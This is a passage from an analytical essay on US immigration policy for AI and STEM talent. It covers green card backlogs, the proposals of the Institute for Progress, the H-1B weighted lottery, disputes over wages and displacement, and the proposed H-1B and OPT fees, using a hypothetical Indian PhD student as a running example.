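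PolicySoup's *S. 1233 (119th) Bill Overview*, an unofficial tracker, still lists the bill in the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill will expire when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, and Durbin is retiring. Democrats will control both houses, and Hakeem Jeffries will probably be Speaker. But he has promised to start with the Dream and Promise Act, for immigrants who arrived as children. That bill would cover some sons and daughters of H-1B workers, according to IANS's *Democrats seek early action on Immigration Bill covering children of H-1B workers* (2026).

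Several Democrats also doubt that companies should recruit abroad while AI threatens office jobs. Mullick (2026), in *H-1B visa program faces an uphill battle in the next Congress*, names the incoming senators Scott Colom and Sherrod Brown among the skeptics. They object to the H-1B, so they might still support green cards for scientists, which don't tie workers to one employer. Even so, an exemption seems unlikely to pass soon.

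### Schedule A, special handling and recapture

IFP has also proposed ways to speed up green cards without new laws. It published most of them in March 2025, while Watney was co-CEO.

One proposal is to add AI occupations to Schedule A, the Labor Department's shortage list, so that employers could skip labor certification. According to the Institute for Progress, the list included engineers and science PhDs when it began in the 1960s. It now covers only nurses and physical therapists.

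Another proposal would extend "special handling", which lets an employer hire a foreigner of exceptional ability if a competitive search found them to be the best candidate, even if a qualified American is available. Only universities can use it now, and only for teaching posts. IFP would open it to university research scientists and to companies working on technologies such as AI.

Neither change would increase the number of green cards. IFP describes Schedule A as a way to prioritize AI within a "fixed pot". An applicant's gain would depend mostly on her country of birth.

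Suppose Kavya has a German classmate, Lena, with an identical job offer. EB-2 currently has no queue for Germans, so certification is most of Lena's wait, and Schedule A would cut perhaps two years from it. Kavya gets her priority date before the Labor Department's long review, so the review takes place while she is already in line. Skipping it might move her up by a few months in a line that lasts decades.

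Kavya might even wait longer. If people like Lena finish their paperwork two years sooner, they will take some of the leftover EB-2 green cards that would otherwise go to Indians. This effect would be mostly temporary, since Lena would have taken a green card eventually. But if the easier process also attracts new applicants, Indians will wait longer unless Congress increases the supply of green cards.

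In his October 2023 executive order on AI, Biden took a first step toward the Schedule A proposal by directing the Labor Department to ask the public whether AI and other STEM occupations had worker shortages. The department requested comments that December, but it had not added any of those occupations to Schedule A when Biden left office.

Recapture is the only one of the three ideas that would increase the supply of green cards, and it could do so only once. IFP counts more than 300,000 green cards that Congress authorized in past years but the government never issued, and proposes making them available to AI workers. If they went to the whole backlog instead, they would cover a little under a quarter of the 1.26 million people waiting in EB-1, EB-2 and EB-3.

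IFP argues that the administration could act alone because Congress has already approved these green cards, but this is legally doubtful. The statute sets a number for each fiscal year and moves unused employment visas to the family categories the next year, so an agency would need a new reading of the law to issue unused visas from past years. Congress passed laws to recapture unused green cards in 2000 and 2005, which suggests it thought legislation was necessary. If the administration acted without it, it would probably be sued, and applicants could not rely on the extra green cards until the courts had ruled.

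### Easier use of existing visas

The O-1A has no cap, so easier rules would let more people come without displacing anyone in a queue. IFP wants the government to say clearly that an O-1A holder may also plan to settle permanently. The current rules partly allow this, but IFP reports that consular officers still reject startup founders who can't prove they intend to leave.

IFP would also give work permits to the spouses of O-1A holders. A couple choosing between San Francisco and London might otherwise lose one income by moving to America. A third proposal would let researchers renew their visas without leaving the country, as most people did until 2004. A pilot program that brought this back ended in April 2024.

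The Biden administration made several changes of this kind. In January 2022, USCIS gave scientists and engineers more examples of evidence they could use for an O-1A. It also told officers to treat a doctorate, particularly in important technologies, as "an especially positive factor" in national interest waiver applications. Officers were also to consider letters of support from federal agencies. Schwarber reports that the State Department extended academic training for STEM students on J-1 exchange visas from 18 to 36 months. The 2023 AI order directed DHS to make further improvements for AI experts, including in the O-1A and EB-2 routes.

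Watney approved of the O-1A changes and said in 2023 that he expected more progress from the executive branch than from Congress.

These changes were close to what Watney and IFP wanted, but this doesn't show that either caused them. IFP is unlikely to have caused the January 2022 guidance, since Watney co-founded it only that year.

The International Entrepreneur Rule is a more plausible example of Watney's personal influence. He told Ben-Achour and Conlon that he had co-written a paper in January 2021 urging the new administration to revive the rule, and it did so within months. But Biden officials had an obvious reason to bring back an Obama program that Trump had frozen, whether or not they read the paper.

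The revived rule also had some practical problems. In 2025, IFP was still asking for premium processing, a faster service, so that founders would trust the program enough to use it.

### Recruiting scientists directly

Most of these reforms help people who already want to come. In his essay for The New Atlantis, Watney argued that the government should also actively recruit promising people. He proposed a "Department of Promigration", a term he took from the economic historian Anton Howes, inside USCIS or the State Department. Its scientifically trained agents would offer recruits permanent residence or even citizenship. The agents would earn bonuses if their recruits later received high salaries, started companies, won grants or wrote widely cited papers.

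The bonuses are the weakest part of the plan. Many of these results take years to appear, and the agent may have left by then. Agents could also earn bonuses by signing up famous people who would have come anyway, when the government should be paying for the difference recruitment makes. In the same essay, Watney criticizes China for relying on metrics that are easy to count, and his agents would have a similar problem.

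His alternative, which avoids some of these problems, was to let a few private institutions each sponsor a set number of visas, as Britain did with its Global Talent visa. The sponsors would help recruits get established and would have their own reputations at stake.

IFP later developed a plan called Project Paperclip 2.0, named after the postwar Operation Paperclip. Neufeld describes it in rebuilding.tech's *Launching Project Paperclip 2.0 to Recruit Top Scientists*. A new Office of Talent Assessment, in the Defense or State Department, would identify leading foreign researchers in fields such as AI and chips. Federally funded research centers would develop methods for predicting who will do important work, and scientists at defense laboratories would suggest candidates. The office would vet the candidates for security risks and help recruits find jobs, housing and schools.

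Neufeld suggests that Congress reserve 80 green cards a year for top scientists, plus others for their families. He wants recruiters to experiment with different offers, because nobody yet knows which ones will persuade these scientists to move. He does not propose the bonuses that Watney does.

Some of these proposals need no new law. The Defense Department already has 100 special H-1B visas for researchers on certain joint projects, and Neufeld says it uses only about 30% of them. The department could also write to USCIS to support a scientist's O-1A or waiver application.

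Neufeld's main example is Erdal Arıkan, a Turkish engineer who earned a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then went home. Arıkan invented polar codes, which correct errors in data transmission, and the Chinese company Huawei used them in 5G. Neufeld argues that America could have denied China its lead in 5G by recruiting him, which seems too strong. Arıkan left in the 1980s and published the codes about twenty years later, in journals that Huawei's engineers could read wherever he lived. A talent scout would have had to recognize his promise two decades before the codes were published.

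In July 2022, the House voted 226 to 201 to adopt a similar proposal, an amendment by the Rhode Island Democrat Jim Langevin to admit scientists essential to national security. The Defense Secretary would have chosen ten a year through a competition, according to Langevin's speech for the amendment, which Vote Smart reproduces. He modeled it on a 1949 law that lets the CIA director obtain permanent residence for people valuable to intelligence work. Neufeld's quota is larger but still tiny compared with the 140,000 employment-based green cards, so it may be easier to pass than a general exemption.

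### The second Trump administration

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025. That did not by itself repeal the 2022 guidance on O-1As and waivers, which USCIS had put in its own policy manual. But USCIS can rewrite the manual without Congress, and its officers have a lot of discretion in applying it.

The president's AI advisers have shown little interest in skilled immigration. David Sacks, Trump's White House AI adviser, said in the winter of 2024–25 that "no one on the AI team will be working on immigration policy", according to Kraus. When the activist Laura Loomer complained about possible green card reforms, Sacks replied that the country should completely seal the border before discussing legal immigration. Watney said Republicans had begun to make this connection between border security and legal immigration.

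In July 2025, someone asked the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios how the administration planned to recruit the world's best AI researchers. He talked mostly about training electricians and other tradespeople.

Trump himself has sounded friendlier. Axios reported that soon after taking office, he told reporters that America had to let "really competent people" in. His best-known offer to them is the Gold Card, which promises faster green card approval for $1 million plus a $15,000 processing fee. Kraus notes that buyers from India and China might still wait years because of the country limits, and that about a third of elite AI researchers come from those countries. The program may therefore help only a few very rich researchers.

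Kraus concluded in November 2025 that the administration was treating AI talent as an afterthought. He also cited a survey about the four-year limit on student visas, then a proposal. Among foreign students who planned to finish a PhD and stay in America, 18% said they would "definitely" not have come under such a rule, and another 31% said they "probably" would not have. People often overstate their reaction to a policy, but even a much smaller drop would reduce the number of researchers available to American AI companies.

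The administration's changes to work permits have made life harder for many of the families IFP wants to attract. People who applied on time to renew their permits could once keep working for up to 540 days while USCIS considered their case. DHS ended that in October 2025 and made the change final a year later, saying it wanted to vet people properly before giving them more time to work. INDIA New England News' *US Ends Automatic Work Permit Extensions* (2026) reports that the rule affects spouses of H-1B workers and people with pending green card applications, who may have to stop working if their permits expire before USCIS decides on their renewals.

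## The H-1B visa and the dispute over American workers

Watney objects that the H-1B weakens workers' bargaining power by tying them to one employer. In January 2025, the Institute for Progress, where he was then co-CEO, criticized the visa lottery for ignoring skill and claimed that a better selection method could almost double the program's economic value without adding visas.

Restrictionists see the same flaws and want fewer visas. In a September 2025 proclamation, Trump accused employers of deliberately using the H-1B to replace Americans with cheaper, less skilled workers. The Center for Immigration Studies wants to end OPT. A DHS spokesperson called OPT "a pipeline for cheap foreign labor" in *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program*.

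The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to labor unions, makes a narrower argument about pay rules. Employers must pay H-1B workers at least the prevailing wage, which the Labor Department sets at four levels for each occupation and area. Level I is the 17th percentile of local pay in the occupation and Level II is the 34th, so a company can legally pay well below the median. The institute also found large gaps between the skill levels employers reported and the education and experience of the people they hired, according to IFP's *A Prescription for Fixing the Prevailing Wage System* (2026). Someone could accept all of this and still want more foreign scientists, provided employers paid them properly.

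### Choosing who gets a visa

Since February 2026, candidates at Level I, the most junior level in an occupation, have had one entry each in the H-1B lottery, and candidates at Level IV have had four.

Suppose Kavya is offered $155,000 as a software developer in San Francisco. She is at Level I, because Level II there starts at about $161,600, so she gets one lottery entry. An older acupuncturist who earns $68,000 in rural southern Ohio is at Level IV and gets four. The wage figures come from the comment IFP (2025) sent to USCIS while the rule was still a proposal.

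In the spring 2025 lottery, USCIS selected about 35% of eligible registrations. At that rate, if the average candidate has about two entries, as seems likely from the 2024 data, a candidate with one entry would be selected about 19% of the time and a candidate with four about 58%. Kavya can probably try three times while she is on OPT. With one entry each time, her chance of losing all three lotteries would be just over half, compared with under 30% if selection were random. She might do better if her employer could justify Level II, as OpenAI did for a PhD it paid $280,000.

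Compensation ranking would sort the candidates by salary and give out visas from the top until none were left. Kavya would rank well above the acupuncturist. No fiscal 2024 candidate earning less than $130,000 would have received a visa.

Neufeld simulated these methods for fiscal 2021 to 2024, using government records that Bloomberg obtained through a lawsuit. The table gives his yearly averages.

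| Method | Median salary | Visas for large outsourcers | Visas for people on student visas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random lottery | $92,000 | 12,300 | 43,000 |
| Lottery weighted by wage level | $95,000 | 13,500 | 40,100 |
| Compensation ranking | $140,000 | 4,800 | 46,200 |
| Lottery weighted by pay, adjusted for local prices and age | $100,000 | 9,300 | 48,200 |

Outsourcers such as Infosys and Cognizant, which supply IT staff to other businesses, gain from the new rule because they sponsor mid-career people in lower-paid occupations. In fiscal 2024, their workers had a higher average wage level than other companies' workers (2.24 against 1.89) but a lower median salary ($90,000 against $98,000).

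The effect on researchers matters more to Watney's argument than the median salary. IFP's *The “Wage Level” Mirage* (2025) estimated that the new rule would raise the number of PhDs who get H-1Bs by 22%, and that ranking applicants by compensation would raise it by 148%.

Ranking by salary also has drawbacks. It suits AI researchers, whom large companies pay very well, but a materials scientist who joins a startup for $110,000 and some shares would probably miss out on a visa. Neufeld doesn't consider a pure ranking ideal and would adjust it for local prices and for age, since a 25-year-old with a $140,000 offer has many more working years ahead than a 64-year-old with a $150,000 offer. The adjusted lottery in the last row keeps the most graduates of American universities, but it raises the median salary by only $8,000.

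The simulations also assume that employers would keep sponsoring the same people in the same way, which they won't. A San Francisco company could move Kavya from Level I to Level IV without a raise by relabeling her $155,000 job as "computer programmer". For fiscal 2027, the first year of the weighted lottery, registrations fell by 80% to 100% at the largest employers that rely on hiring from abroad, which by then faced a $100,000 fee. Outsourcers may therefore have gained much less than Neufeld predicted.

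In September 2026, about six months after the first weighted draw, IFP was still using simulated salaries to describe the draw's winners. The salaries came from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which estimated average pay at about $122,000 under the new rule and $167,000 under a wage ranking. The difference supports Neufeld's view that ranking would select much better-paid workers, though it comes from another simulation.

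### Whether H-1B workers are underpaid

George Borjas, an economist who has long argued that immigration lowers some Americans' wages, estimated in a 2026 working paper that H-1B workers earn 16% less than comparable natives. The administration relied on that paper to justify a new H-1B fee. Jiaxin He and Adam Ozimek corrected what they saw as errors in Borjas's analysis and got a gap of 5%. Michael Clemens made several corrections of his own and found that H-1B workers earn 6% more than natives in similar jobs. Clemens has received support from Coefficient Giving, where Watney now works.

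Clemens and Borjas both compare H-1B workers' pay with that of similar natives, and Clemens started from Borjas's own analysis. They disagree about how to handle the data to make that comparison fair, not about economic theory. Because corrections can move the estimate by 22 percentage points, Borjas's original figure looks unreliable, but Clemens's figure also depends on choices that another economist might make differently.

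IFP made its own comparison in March 2026 and conceded a good deal to the critics. It found that 53.6% of new H-1B workers under the cap earned less than the median native with the same occupation, area, education and experience. It concluded that the prevailing-wage system was failing to protect Americans, and it criticized David Bier of the Cato Institute, who supports more immigration, for assuming that the system worked. Watney left IFP in 2026 and may not agree with all the papers it published that year.

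The 53.6% figure is only slightly higher than the share of comparable natives who earn less than their own median, which is about half by definition. Low pay is a more serious problem at "H-1B-dependent" employers. A company of more than 50 people is H-1B-dependent if at least 15% of its staff hold the visa. At these employers, the median H-1B worker earns 9.9% less than a similar American, whereas at other employers the median H-1B worker earns 2.8% more. In custom computer programming, 78% of H-1B workers earn less than the native median, compared with 14% in computer manufacturing.

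This pattern fits the Economic Policy Institute's complaint fairly well, since some companies seem to have built a business on the gap between the legal minimum and the market wage. It fits the proclamation's broader accusation less well. It also complicates Watney's point about bargaining power, because other employers pay their H-1B workers slightly more than similar Americans even though those workers' visas are tied to them in the same way. The tie to one employer therefore can't fully explain the low pay.

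As a remedy, the Labor Department proposed in March 2026 to raise the four wage levels from the 17th, 34th, 50th and 67th percentiles of local pay to the 34th, 52nd, 70th and 88th. IFP objects that the department would still compare each salary with the pay of everyone in the occupation, whatever their age or education, and cites two real petitions as examples. NVIDIA offered $225,000 to a 31-year-old with a computer science doctorate, about $22,600 more than the median for similar Americans, but the new rule would have blocked the petition. Cognizant offered a 39-year-old engineer in Texas $74,443, about $13,400 less than similar Americans earn, and the rule would have allowed it.

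IFP prefers Experience Benchmarking, an alternative on which the department also asked for comments. Employers would have to report each worker's actual education and experience and pay at least the median wage of Americans with the same qualifications in that job and area. The wage levels would then measure how far a worker's pay exceeds that of their peers, so the weighted lottery would no longer favor people simply for being senior.

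IFP can claim that this method would classify workers with 100% accuracy only because it defines accuracy by the same benchmark the method uses. The method is also stricter than an equal-pay rule. A foreigner who earned as much as an American colleague would be refused a visa if both earned a little less than the median. More than half of recent H-1B workers under the cap would have failed the test. IFP seems willing to accept that, which makes it tougher on wages than its support for skilled immigration might suggest.

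The department's rule reached the White House budget office for final review in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes as rule advances* (2026). It would also cover most employment-based green cards. Sunil reports in *US Department of Labor proposes major updates to PERM program* (2026) that in the same month the department proposed stricter recruitment requirements for labor certification. Kavya's employer might therefore have to search harder for an American before sponsoring her.

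### Whether Americans lose jobs

Pay alone does not show whether foreign workers displace Americans. A foreign worker who earns as much as an American might still take a job the American would have had, and an underpaid one might help a company grow and hire more people.

Some of the best evidence of displacement comes from the visa lottery. The economists Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen compared companies that won and lost H-1B draws for fiscal 2006 and 2007. Because the draws were random, later differences between winners and losers were probably due to the visas. The winners' total employment hardly rose, which suggests that the H-1B workers mostly filled jobs the companies would otherwise have given to other people, though not necessarily Americans. The winners did not clearly patent more either, and there was some evidence that they had higher profits and lower average pay.

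Giovanni Peri, Kevin Shih and Chad Sparber studied whole cities and found that wages of native college graduates grew faster where H-1B policy brought in more foreign STEM workers. IFP cites their conclusion that these workers can explain 30% to 50% of American productivity growth between 1990 and 2010.

The two findings are compatible, because a company may hire one engineer in place of another while other businesses in the city benefit from the new engineer's ideas, which a comparison of companies would miss. But the lottery study has the cleaner design, and 30% to 50% is a very large share for one visa program. Cities can also grow by attracting workers and businesses from elsewhere in the country, so a city's gain isn't always a national one. Neither study looked specifically at AI researchers, who might add much more than the typical H-1B worker.

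"Brain Freeze", a paper for the National Academies, estimated what America would lose if the number of foreigners graduating from its universities fell by a third. After ten years, the economy would be between $220 billion and $439 billion smaller, or roughly 1%, and the average household would have between $1,820 and $3,645 less income.

The one-third fall is an assumption rather than a forecast of any particular policy's effect. The result also depends on how much each graduate adds to other people's productivity, which the studies of companies and cities leave uncertain. The loss would be smaller if American students filled some of the empty places. IFP suggests that large cuts to the H-1B could cause a similar loss, but this is a rougher guess because many H-1B workers did not study in the United States.

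### The fees

Trump's proclamation set a $100,000 fee for new H-1B workers coming from abroad. The fee didn't apply to people changing status inside the United States, so an employer could have moved Kavya from her student visa to an H-1B without paying it.

The courts disagreed about whether the president could impose the $100,000 fee. A federal judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025. Another federal court struck it down in June 2026 for violating the separation of powers and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules (Thyagarajan, *Here is why US Court struck down President Donald Trump’s $100,000 H-1B*). The government then stopped collecting the fee. In July, an appeals court in Boston refused to suspend the June order (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*).

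Trump renewed the fee anyway on September 18. It now expires on September 21, 2027, according to Sen's *Trump renews $100,000 H-1B fee for another year, targets layoffs* (2026). He also ordered agencies to consider whether a sponsor had laid off workers in the past year or planned to, though layoffs would not automatically disqualify the sponsor, according to IANS's *Trump renews $100,000 H-1B fee, targets layoffs* (2026). Xinhua reported that a second judge blocked the fee later that month.

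Meanwhile, DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), published in August, had proposed charging $103,265 for every petition under the cap, including petitions for people already in the country. Kavya's employer would therefore pay about $106,900 in fees, compared with the roughly $3,600 a typical employer pays now. Universities and other exempt employers would pay nothing extra.

DHS says the fee revenue would help pay for the legal immigration system, and 64% of it would go to agencies other than USCIS. IFP argues that this is illegal, because the statute allows fees only for "adjudication and naturalization services" and the new total fee would be about 175 times what USCIS spends on a petition. DHS assumes that employers would still fill all 85,000 places.

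The fee's effect also depends on the dispute over wages. A worker who earns $92,000, 16% less than a comparable American, saves the employer about $17,500 a year, or $105,000 over six years, which is roughly the size of the fee. If Borjas is right, many employers could pay the fee out of those savings. If Clemens is right, the typical employer saves nothing on wages, and the fee would mostly tax the hiring of workers who don't undercut American wages.

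IFP estimates that employers would have filed about 243,000 petitions for fiscal 2026 without a cap, so demand would have to fall by 65% before any visas went unused. Borjas's simulation shows a fall of 63%, so employers would still just fill the cap. With Clemens's wage estimate, the same method gives a fall of 78%, and employers would use 38% fewer visas.

Experience with the first fee points to an even larger drop. Petitions for workers abroad fell by 91%, and the monthly decline grew from 81% to more than 97% while the fee was in force. DHS calls this a short-term shock, but that is hard to reconcile with a decline that kept growing. Still, the 91% figure probably overstates the new fee's effect, because employers could avoid the first fee by hiring foreigners already in the country and couldn't avoid the new one so easily. In an IFP survey, companies that sponsor H-1B workers expected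 a median reduction of 77.5%, but they had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

IFP accepts that a higher fee could direct visas toward the workers employers value most. It suggests that USCIS start the fee at $103,265 and lower it in rounds until employers commit to all 85,000 places, with every employer paying the final price. USCIS would not have to guess the right fee, though IFP thinks Congress would have to authorize the auction.

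The proposed OPT fee would affect Kavya earlier. DHS justifies the fee partly by citing schools and employers that sell students a way to stay, and calls OPT a "magnet for fraud", according to de Guzman (2026), in *Trump Administration Proposes $70K Fee for International Students to Work in U.S*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce agrees that the fraud is serious but calls the fee a "prohibitive tax" that would fall mostly on honest schools and employers. Shen (2026), in *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training*, presents the Chamber's argument that DHS may charge only what it costs to run the program. A student who also did an internship before graduating might trigger the fee three times.

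Ending a payroll tax exemption would be a better answer to the complaint about cheap labor. Many foreign students and their employers are exempt from Social Security and Medicare taxes, which saves the employer $7,650 a year on a $100,000 salary. In January 2026, IFP published a paper on how ending this exemption for OPT workers could raise tens of billions of dollars. The exemption generally lasts five calendar years, so Kavya would probably have used it up during her PhD, and ending it would cost her employer little or nothing. By contrast, if DHS adopts both of its proposed fees, her university and employer could together owe more than $203,000 for three years of OPT and an H-1B.
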